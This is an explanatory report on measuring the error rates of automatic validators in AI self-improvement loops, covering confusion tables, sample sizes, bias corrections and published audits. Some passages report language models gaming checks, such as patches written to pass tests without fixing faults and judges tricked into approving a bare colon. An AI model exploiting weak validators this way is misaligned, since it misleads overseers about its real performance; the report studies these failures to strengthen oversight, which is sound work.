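# How to evaluate the validators in automated self-improvement loops

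## What does a validator do in a self-improvement loop, and how can it be wrong?

In an automated self-improvement loop, an AI system proposes outputs or changes to itself, an automatic check examines them, and the system carries forward whatever passes. The changes may affect a language model's numerical weights, the written instructions that steer it, or the software around it. People have speculated about such systems for decades, but most of the practical work is recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

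The validator is the automatic check that determines whether an output is rewarded or a change is kept. Researchers also loosely call it a verifier, checker, judge or gate. Chen and colleagues argue that every self-improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. A loop depends more on that claim when people are less involved. In some loops, a person reviews each change. In most of the work they surveyed, the verdict is automatic and people audit the results afterwards, while in a fully closed loop nobody audits them.

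### One pass through the loop

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a loop that repairs customer-service agents. An agent here is a language model that holds conversations and uses tools, for example to cancel an airline booking.

1. Propose. The platform reads records of past conversations and finds the agent cancelling bookings without asking the customer. It drafts a new version of the agent's standing instructions (its prompt) with an added line: "confirm before any cancellation".
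2. Check. The validator, in this case another language model acting as a judge, assesses the revision.
3. Keep or discard. If the validator approves, the revision replaces the incumbent, which is the version now in use. If not, the incumbent stays. Wang and Qi's platform also has a third outcome: it refuses to decide, and leaves the matter to a person, when nobody has measured the validator's quality or when no copy of the old version would survive.
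4. Release. The new prompt goes live. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), who describe a similar loop in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, release in stages and keep the previous version so that they can go back to it.
5. Observe. The platform records the new conversations, and these supply the failures from which the next pass starts. LinkedIn's loop usually runs weekly.

The check varies widely between systems. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes some loops that check only whether a modified file compiles, others that require a higher benchmark score, and a few that write notes into their own memory and keep every note unchecked. Omitting the check can substantially reduce performance. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting faked medical images, testing changes before admitting them contributed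 17.5 points of performance, compared with at most 6.5 for any of the system's mechanisms for reflecting on its mistakes.

### Three jobs for one check

Besides approving releases, a validator may supply the reward in training. The model writes several answers to the same question, the validator marks each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A validator may also pick the best of several candidates. For example, the model writes 32 answers and submits the one with the highest score, and its weights don't change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of validators for robots, uses almost the same three categories, but with measuring a robot's performance in place of approving a release.

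The distinction matters because the same error rate can do more damage in one job than in another. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the verdicts of a validator for school mathematics problems. When this validator picked the best of 32 answers, it delivered 57% of the improvement that a perfect one would have. When it supplied the training reward, the model kept 91% of the attainable improvement in one run and 106% in the other, so Hou could not detect a loss. These results show that the damage differs between the two jobs, but two runs of one small model are too few to establish by how much.

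### Kinds of validator and their habits

An answer-matching rule extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. For example, it may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify!*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compiles 58 studies of validator errors. In one, a rule of this kind rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones.

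Tests run a program and compare its behaviour with what the test writer expected. They tend to err by accepting wrong programs, since a program can be wrong in a place that no test covers. On a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model wrote the tests for such repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

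Proof checkers come closest to certainty. A program such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but it certifies only the formal statement, which a person or model has to translate from the original problem. *JURY-RL* (2026) used formal proofs as a training reward, and about 85% of the answers that passed were right. The share of right answers that passed rose from about 30% with one verification attempt to nearly 90% with sixteen.

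Model judges are language models that grade a response. They tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On the same 500 problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and researchers have induced some judges to approve a response that was only a colon. But one learned grader in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a validator's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and that its family is a poor predictor.

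A statistical comparison runs two versions side by side and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. At LinkedIn, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned users to the old support agent or the self-evolved one for two weeks. The self-evolved agent resolved 42.7% of product and technical questions without a human, compared with 33.7% for the old one, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 8.4 to 9.6 points. A comparison like this can still be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, and it can miss a real improvement that is too small to detect.

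### An error about an output and an error about a change

Unlike a rule or a judge, which usually checks whether one output is right, the LinkedIn comparison checks whether the new version is better. That depends on every task the system will meet, including the ones it already handled well, so a validator that judges single outputs reliably can still be wrong about whether a change is an improvement.

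A tutorial from OpenAI shows how easily judging one output can be confused with judging a new prompt. In *Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues build an agent that summarises sections of a pharmaceutical document. Four graders score each summary: a check for chemical names, a check of length, a measure of text similarity and a model judge. If too few graders pass the summary and its average score is too low, another model rewrites the prompt and the agent tries again. The loop accepts a rewritten prompt as soon as its summary of the current section passes, without comparing it with the old prompt on earlier sections.

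Such comparisons do find conflicts. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 new rules for itself over 16 runs, and the validator promoted 1,244 of them. In 211 cases, the validator rejected a rule that had measurably improved performance on the current task because the rule damaged protected behaviour. The protected cases were sparse, so the true number of conflicts may well be higher.

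A validator can also make the opposite mistake and reject a useful change. Zhou and colleagues imagine an agent whose literature searches keep failing. It edits its own code to log the details of each request, and the cause can later be found in the log: the search tool does not accept the agent's date format. The logging edit does not fix the searches by itself, so a validator that keeps only changes that raise the score would reject it and prevent the later repair. Whether this counts as a false rejection depends on what "better" means, which the people who measure the validator have to decide beforehand.

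*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) judged each rewrite of an agent's code only by whether it preserved the code's behaviour. Of 470 rewrites, 217 changed behaviour and 253 did not. The tests that came with the code rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing rewrites. A test suite that the researchers generated for the purpose rejected 59.9% of them, but also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the rewrites that preserved behaviour. In a live loop, however, some changes in behaviour are intended, and tests that check for the old behaviour would reject those too.

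### The four outcomes

Suppose a loop proposes 10,000 changes, of which 500 are good, meaning better than the incumbent. A trustworthy reference check, slower and more expensive than the validator, has identified the good ones. The validator, which we'll call B, accepts 5% of the bad changes and rejects 10% of the good ones. In practice, one can only estimate these rates from a sample. The figures are invented, but they produce a table with the same four cells as any real evaluation.

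| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | a = 450 | b = 50 | 500 |
| Bad changes | c = 475 | d = 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells. With N for the total:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Validator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all candidates that are good | (a + b) / N | 5% |
| False-accept rate (FAR) | share of bad candidates accepted | c / (c + d) | 5% |
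| False-reject rate (FRR) | share of good candidates rejected | b / (a + b) | 10% |
| Accuracy | share of verdicts that are right | (a + d) / N | 94.75% |
| Precision | share of accepted candidates that are good | a / (a + c) | 48.6% |
| Youden's J | margin over chance | 1 − FAR − FRR | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | agreement with the reference check | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.64 |

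Terminology differs between papers. Many papers write "false positive" for a false accept and "false negative" for a false reject. Cheng and colleagues use "FAR" for false-alarm rate, which this report calls the FRR.

The two error rates should be considered together because each uses only one row of the table, as *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* points out. When a validator's verdict depends on whether a score passes a threshold, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris-recognition systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore fixes the false-positive rate and compares systems on the false-negative rate. It states that a single number cannot describe such a system's accuracy.

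Validator B's accuracy is high but means very little. A validator that rejected all 10,000 changes would be right 9,500 times, so its accuracy would be 95%, higher than B's, even though the loop would halt because no changes were accepted. For this reason, Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn against using accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

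Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good. Validator B accepts 5% of the 9,500 bad outputs (475) and 90% of the 500 good ones (450), so slightly more than half of what it accepts is bad. Precision therefore depends on both the quality of the validator and the quality of the outputs it judges. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) raises this caution about its own results. Its two model validators differed in precision, but each had judged the outputs of a different trained model, so part of the difference may be due to those models.

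J is the acceptance rate for good candidates minus the acceptance rate for bad ones, here 90% minus 5%, so it does not depend on the share of candidates that are good. A J of 0 means that the validator is equally likely to accept good and bad candidates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to describe validators that supply training rewards.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does depend on the base rate. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that it equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and the share of candidates accepted. For B that factor is about 0.75, so a J of 0.85 gives an MCC of 0.64. By convention, the MCC is 0 for a validator that always gives the same verdict. Wang and Qi found such a validator on their own platform. It was a model judge meant to penalise unbalanced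 training data, but it had returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data.

Even the MCC hides how a validator's errors divide between false accepts and false rejects. Wang and Qi compared two validators on the airline tasks. A model judge had an FAR of 10%, an FRR of 21% and an MCC of 0.70. A rule that matched the agent's actions against a reference list had an FAR of 21%, an FRR of 12% and an MCC of 0.67. With only 20 tasks, the difference in error rates may be due to chance, but if it is real, the rule accepts about twice as many failures as the judge at nearly the same MCC. Reporting the total, the base rate and the two error rates avoids this problem because, as Chicco and colleagues note, the entire table can be rebuilt from those four numbers.

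### What the table leaves out

The table counts every bad change once, regardless of severity. Among B's 475 false accepts, an unnecessary sentence in the prompt counts the same as an instruction that leads the agent to issue improper refunds.

A validator also gives each change a single label, good or bad, which hides regressions after release, meaning cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. When Wang and Qi deployed three approved changes on 50 test tasks, the outcome changed on 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Eighteen outcomes improved and 20 worsened, so the average barely changed.

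Cost is also missing. *ExecCritic* (2026) proposes a release rule that requires a new version to meet separate conditions for quality, regression, infrastructure failures and cost, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another.

The last omission is delay. Cheng and colleagues' generated tests take 3.5 seconds per decision, whereas LinkedIn's comparison took two weeks. Until the validator accepts a good change, users keep encountering the fault that the change would fix.

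## How are a validator's error rates measured?

The table for validator B depends on already knowing which 500 of the 10,000 changes were good. In practice, an evaluator takes a sample of candidates, runs both the validator and a reference check on each one, and counts the four combinations of verdicts. Researchers often call the labelled sample a calibration set.

The reference can take several forms. Wang and Qi checked whether the airline's database was in the correct state after each conversation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, to label 8,000 answers to mathematics questions. People then labelled 1,000 examples to check GPT-4o, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

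Some evaluators avoid labelling by building cases whose correct verdict follows from how they made them. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a validator rejects one of these rewrites, that is a false reject. Changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, produce cases the validator should reject. The method takes little effort per case, and Xin collected 307,420 verdicts with it. But a real model does not produce these rewrites in the same proportions as the test set, so the results are better evidence of where a validator fails than of how often it would fail in a live loop.

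### Enough bad cases and enough good ones

A sample needs bad cases to measure the FAR and good cases to measure the FRR. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 automatic checks that coding models wrote for office tasks at the data company Scale AI. All 603 gave full marks to the correct reference documents, which is evidence only about the FRR. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the document for each of 38 tasks, and not one document failed. In 25 tasks the score stayed perfect. In the other 13, an individual check caught the error, but its result was averaged with those of the other checks, so the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

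A random sample may contain too few good or bad changes to measure both error rates precisely. If only 5% of changes are good, as in validator B's loop, a random sample of 200 contains about 190 bad changes and 10 good ones, and rejecting one more of the good ones raises the measured FRR by 10 percentage points. An evaluator can deliberately add good changes without distorting either error rate, as long as the added changes are typical, but the base rate and precision must then be measured on a random sample. Checking only the accepted changes, which are the ones people see in use, measures precision but neither error rate.

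Sometimes a validator crashes or times out and returns no verdict. One of the four answer checkers that Xin tested gave a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and was right about every one it judged. Its false rejection rate on these rewrites is 0% if the evaluator leaves out the missing verdicts and 12.7% if the loop treats a missing verdict as a rejection. The evaluator should handle missing verdicts the same way the live loop does.

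### When the reference is wrong

Small errors in the reference can badly distort the measured error rate for the rarer cases. Suppose the reference labels 1% of bad changes as good and makes no other mistakes. In validator B's loop, this adds 95 bad changes to the 500 good ones. B correctly rejects about 90 of the 95, but the evaluator counts these as false rejects, so B's measured FRR rises from 10% to 24%.

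If the validator and the reference make the same mistakes, the validator looks better than it is. If B instead accepts all 95 of the mislabelled changes, its measured FAR falls from 5% to 4% and its measured FRR from 10% to 8.4%. Shared mistakes are a particular danger when the validator and the reference are both language models. Gupta and Joshi report a study of nine leading model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the nine judges together were worth about two independent votes.

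References for software are often too strict. *MBPP* is a collection of short programming problems, each with a few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used a larger set of tests for these problems as the reference. For one family of models, it also inspected every program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Only about half of these programs were actually wrong, so counting them all as false accepts would have roughly doubled the number.

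Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a similar problem with repairs to real software. A language model tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the fault. Its patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%. Rajan compared them with the official fixes and found that on three of those tasks the patches were correct, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. (The figure of 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi quote comes from an earlier version of this audit.) A stronger attacking model raised the share to 57.8%, so the share depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

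Even the official fix is an imperfect reference, since a patch can differ from it and still be right. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and differed from the official fix. On an input described in the task, 19.4% behaved differently from the fix, but a model reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the patch followed the task's description more closely than the official fix did. A second model reviewer agreed that most of the 6.9% were wrong and added others, giving a plausible range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled any of these cases.

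### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the true FAR is f and the evaluator tests n independent bad cases. The probability that the validator rejects all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. If no false accept occurs, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every f for which this probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent bad cases, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the FAR |
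|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a validator accepts none of n bad cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false accept rate (FAR) is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the FAR is at most 5%, an evaluator needs 59 bad cases with no false accepts, or 93 with one.

The same arithmetic applies to the FRR, with good cases in place of bad ones. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample needs about 1,180 candidates to include 59 good ones, but only about 62 to include 59 bad ones. The FRR therefore takes much more work to measure, unless the evaluator can find or construct good cases.

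### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually are not. For example, Wang and Qi compared validators on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They ran an airline agent four times on each of 20 tasks and applied every validator to the resulting 80 runs.

| Validator | MCC | FAR | FRR | Share accepted | Runs it applies to |
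|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: database state plus required messages | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 80 |
| Database state alone | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 80 |
| Model judge | 0.70 | 10% | 21% | 43% | 80 |
| Match with a reference list of actions | 0.67 | 21% | 12% | 53% | 72 |
| Required messages alone | undefined | undefined | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Accept everything | 0.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |

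The model judge accepted 4 of the 42 failed runs, a FAR of 10%. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of about 20%. But all four false accepts came from one task, so the judge made one mistake and repeated it. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to about 37%. The judge's eight false rejects came from two tasks. When Wang and Qi resampled whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval for the judge's MCC ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

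They calculate that showing an FAR of at most 5% would take about 59 separate tasks that the agent fails. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so repeating runs on it would not be enough, no matter how many were done.

The database check gets a perfect score mainly because it is nearly the same as the reference, which consisted of the database comparison alone on 76 of the 80 runs. The message check applied to only four runs, all of them good, so we can't tell from this test whether it ever accepts a bad one.

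Statisticians express this kind of clustering as an effective sample size. If each task has k runs and the errors within a task have correlation ρ, the k runs carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this correlation for eight answers by one small model to the same question, which is how many training algorithms group answers. The correlation was 0.53, so the eight answers carried as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for formatting errors and between 0.38 and 0.69 for errors involving fractions, roots and other structured answers. Gupta and Joshi caution that part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. Either way, an evaluator with a fixed budget learns more about error rates from new tasks than from more runs of old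 ones.

### A validator that always gives the same score

Counting a validator's errors does not show why it is wrong, and some faults are easier to find by changing the input. For example, the platform judge from the previous section gave balanced and unbalanced training data the same score. The platform had treated the judge as working because it always returned a score and never reported an error.

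Wang and Qi tested this judge in 37 configurations, varying the underlying model, the prompt, how the score was requested, the agent and the number of distinct tasks in the data. In each configuration they raised the share of examples from the most common task through four levels. In 9 of the 37 configurations, the score was the same at all four levels. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone does not show that the model was the cause. A comparison on identical inputs is better evidence. As the data became less balanced, the small model's score stayed constant while both larger models' scores fell. With another agent, the small model responded correctly when the data covered three tasks but failed when it covered four, five or eight, so checking the judge in one configuration does not show that it works in another.

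Two cheap tests expose the fault:

1. Delete the signal. The evaluator copies a real input, removes everything that reveals the property the validator should judge, and compares the scores. If they do not change, the validator is ignoring the property. This took Wang and Qi 40 calls to the model.
2. Check the settings. The evaluator lists the technical settings on which the validator relies, such as a fixed output format, and for each one sends an input that would get a different answer if the system ignored the setting. Three of Wang and Qi's settings failed. In one case, the company's own software silently dropped the request for a fixed format.

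A more specific prompt fixed the problem. The original contained a general instruction to penalise imbalance. The new version capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge kept to the cap in all 30 runs, whereas with the old wording it had never scored the same inputs that low.

A constant verdict can also come from the software around a judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, but the release gate flagged none of the conversations. By the rule of three, the gate catches at most 13% of such defects, so its FAR for them is at least 87%. The model judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the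 agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so a better judge would not have changed its verdicts.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Once an evaluator knows the two error rates, they can correct a pass rate that the validator reports. Let θ be the share of candidates that are truly good and p the share that the validator accepts. The validator accepts a fraction 1 − FRR of the good candidates and a fraction FAR of the bad ones, so

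p = θ(1 − FRR) + (1 − θ)FAR = FAR + J × θ

For validator B, p = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%, which matches the 925 acceptances in its table. The reported pass rate is almost twice the true one. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − FAR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that the uncorrected rate is too high when θ is below FAR / (FAR + FRR) and too low when θ is above it. For validator B, the two errors cancel out at a true rate of 33%. The uncorrected rate therefore tends to make mediocre systems look better than they are and excellent systems look worse.

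The correction has a price, because the error rates are themselves estimates. With n unlabelled candidates, m₀ labelled bad ones and m₁ labelled good ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FAR(1 − FAR)/m₀ + θ² FRR(1 − FRR)/m₁] / J²

For validator B, with 10,000 unlabelled changes and 100 labelled changes of each kind, this gives an estimate of 5% plus or minus 4.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FAR, because nearly all changes are bad. The best division of the 200 labels is about 14 bad changes for each good one, which narrows the margin to 3.7 points. Labelling 200 random changes and ignoring the validator gives a smaller margin of about 3 points, so at this base rate the evaluator should use the labels directly.

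The correction is more worthwhile when one calibration set can be used for many estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They resampled whole papers to account for clustering in their confidence intervals. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs.

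The correction is impossible when J is 0, because the formula then divides by zero. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with their release gate. A gate that passes every conversation has a pass rate of 100% however good or bad the agent is, so the true rate can't be recovered from its verdicts.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

A self-improvement loop usually needs to know whether a new version is better than the incumbent, more than it needs either version's exact pass rate. If the validator has the same error rates for both, the FAR cancels out:

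p(new) − p(old) = J × [θ(new) − θ(old)]

The observed difference has the right sign but is smaller than the true difference. With validator B, a true improvement from 50% to 60% appears as an improvement from 47.5% to 56%, or 8.5 points instead of 10. A validator with a J of 0.5 would halve the difference, so detecting it would take about four times as many test cases as with a perfect validator.

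If a change to the agent also alters the validator's error rates, the measured effect can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a new prompt makes an agent sound more confident, so that the FAR rises from 5% to 10% while the FRR stays at 10%. If the true success rate falls from 50% to 48%, the observed success rate still rises from 47.5% to 48.4%, and the loop would accept the new prompt as an improvement.

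Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Two model judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

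Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Using separate rates for each model in the Rogan–Gladen formula removed the confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the labelled answers and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true difference.

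The comparison was still wrong on mathematics questions, where the judges' J values were much higher, between 0.40 and 0.67. The true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, but both judges put Gemma about 4 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. An evaluator who compares versions therefore needs labelled outputs from both. With labels from the incumbent alone, the evaluator can't tell whether the validator treats the new version differently. The error rates may also shift as a loop continues.

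### What audits have found

Published audits cover most kinds of validator, but they calculate error rates using different denominators. Some report a false acceptance rate (FAR) or a false rejection rate (FRR). Others report the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeded.

| Validator | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
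| Three answer-matching rules, mathematics | about 1% or less of accepted answers | 5–22% of right answers | Huang and colleagues |
| The same rules, general science | 0–2% of accepted answers | 42–65% of right answers | Huang and colleagues |
| Answer-matching rule, 500 mathematics problems | 0% of wrong answers | 10.4% of right answers | Gupta and Joshi |
| Four answer checkers, equivalent rewrites | not applicable | 4.8–46.2% of rewrites, including missing verdicts | Xin |
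| Original *MBPP* tests | 15.3% of programs that the larger set rejects | not given | Gupta and Joshi |
| Tests for real software repairs | attacker succeeds on 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks | not given | Rajan |
| Model-written tests for such repairs | not given | 61.9% of tests reject the correct repair | Rajan |
| Formal proof of a model-translated answer | 15.5% of accepted answers | not given | Gupta and Joshi |
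| Model judge, the same 500 problems | 33.6% of wrong answers | 16.2% of right answers | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak model judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak model judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Learned grader AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% of wrong answers | 39.2% of right answers | Gupta and Joshi |

These audits mostly confirm the pattern described in the previous section, that answer-matching rules tend to make false rejects while tests and model judges tend to make false accepts. Many of the rules' errors are trivial. In the default configuration of one popular library, Xin traced 93.0% of the false rejects to spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Two configurations of that library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so an error rate means little unless the evaluator reports the exact configuration.

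The rules' high precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues measured it on answers from a strong model. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and a rule accepts 95% of those. Even if 99% of the answers it accepts are right, it could still accept nearly 9% of the wrong ones. The audit that found no false accepts on the 500 problems is more direct evidence, because it measures the share of wrong answers accepted.

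Every group has exceptions. One of Xin's four checkers allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts answers that are off by one only when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Its average FAR on off-by-one answers was 16.0%, which mostly reflects how many large numbers the sample contained. The other three checkers rejected all of these answers.

Human-written tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same software benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI selected hard tasks, the share for the whole benchmark may be much lower.

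AceMath-7B-RM is the only judge with a low false acceptance rate (FAR), but the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so the low rate may not hold for real mistakes.

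## Why does a low false-accept rate not make a good validator?

A validator can get a false-accept rate (FAR) of 0% simply by rejecting every change. As the first section showed, such a validator judges 95% of the changes in the running example correctly, but the system never improves. The FAR depends only on the bad changes, so it isn't affected by how the validator treats the good ones.

A rule that never accepts a change would look ideal if it were judged only by how far the system falls below its earlier performance. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), which gives a general model of the rules by which self-improvement loops accept changes, therefore reports the total gain beside every measure of such a fall. It also proves that a loop stalls once no available proposal can pass its rule.

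### How summary scores rank two validators

Many validators are strict, though few reject everything. Suppose validator A has an FAR of 1% and a false-reject rate (FRR) of 60%, and judges the same 10,000 changes as validator B.

| | Validator A | Validator B | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| FRR | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Good changes accepted, of 500 | 200 | 450 | 0 |
| Bad changes accepted, of 9,500 | 95 | 475 | 0 |
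| Accuracy | 96.05% | 94.75% | 95% |
| Precision | 67.8% | 48.6% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |

A has higher accuracy and precision, while B has higher F1, J and MCC. The rankings differ because the scores weight the four cells of the table differently.

Accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally. Validator A makes 395, the validator that rejects everything makes 500, and validator B makes 525. Since 19 of every 20 changes are bad, accuracy mostly measures how often a validator rejects bad changes.

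Precision depends only on the accepted changes, so the 300 good changes that A rejects do not lower it. A validator that accepted one good change and rejected the other 9,999 changes would have 100% precision.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of good changes accepted. In terms of the table's cells, it is 2a / (2a + b + c), which leaves out d, the correct rejections. Chicco and Jurman point out that F1 also changes if the evaluator swaps the two labels. If the task is treated as catching bad changes instead of finding good ones, the same verdicts give F1 scores of 0.979 for A, 0.974 for the validator that rejects everything, and 0.972 for B.

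J gives the two error rates equal weight. Each good change wrongly rejected lowers J by 1/500, and each bad change wrongly accepted lowers it by 1/9,500. At this base rate, rejecting a good change therefore lowers J 19 times as much as accepting a bad one, which explains B's large lead.

The MCC also accounts for precision. Chicco and colleagues show that it is the geometric mean of J and markedness. Markedness is the share of accepted changes that are good plus the share of rejected changes that are bad, minus 1. A's markedness is 0.65 and B's is 0.48, so B's lead is smaller on the MCC than on J.

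None of these weights reflects how much harm a bad change does. Replacing A with B adds 250 good changes and 380 bad ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad change is compared with a missed improvement.

Accuracy and F1 can also rank real judges differently from J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations in language models' responses. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge had higher accuracy and F1, but its J was 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the first.

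Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing a judge that will compare models, because J is the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between them. They report it as balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

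Deciding which changes to keep is a different task, and J can be a poor guide to it. In another of their examples, 200 of 1,000 responses contain the target behaviour. One judge flags 40 of the 200 and nothing else, while a second flags 50 of the 200 and 20 of the other 800. The second judge has the higher J (0.225 compared with 0.20). If each flag meant accepting a change, the second judge would accept ten more improvements than the first but also 20 bad changes, which many loop owners would refuse.

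### The same error rates at different base rates

A low FAR also doesn't guarantee that most accepted changes are good. The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of good changes for each bad one:

odds among accepted changes = odds among all changes × (1 − FRR) / FAR

Validator A multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.01 = 40, and B multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 1:19, so A raises them to 40:19 and B raises them to 18:19.

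| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| 1% | 28.8% | 15.4% |

When only 1% of changes are good, more than 70% of the changes that A accepts are bad, even though A rejects 99% of bad changes. This base rate can also change which validator ranks higher. B has higher accuracy than A only when more than 7.4% of changes are good, and higher F1 only when more than 2.2% are.

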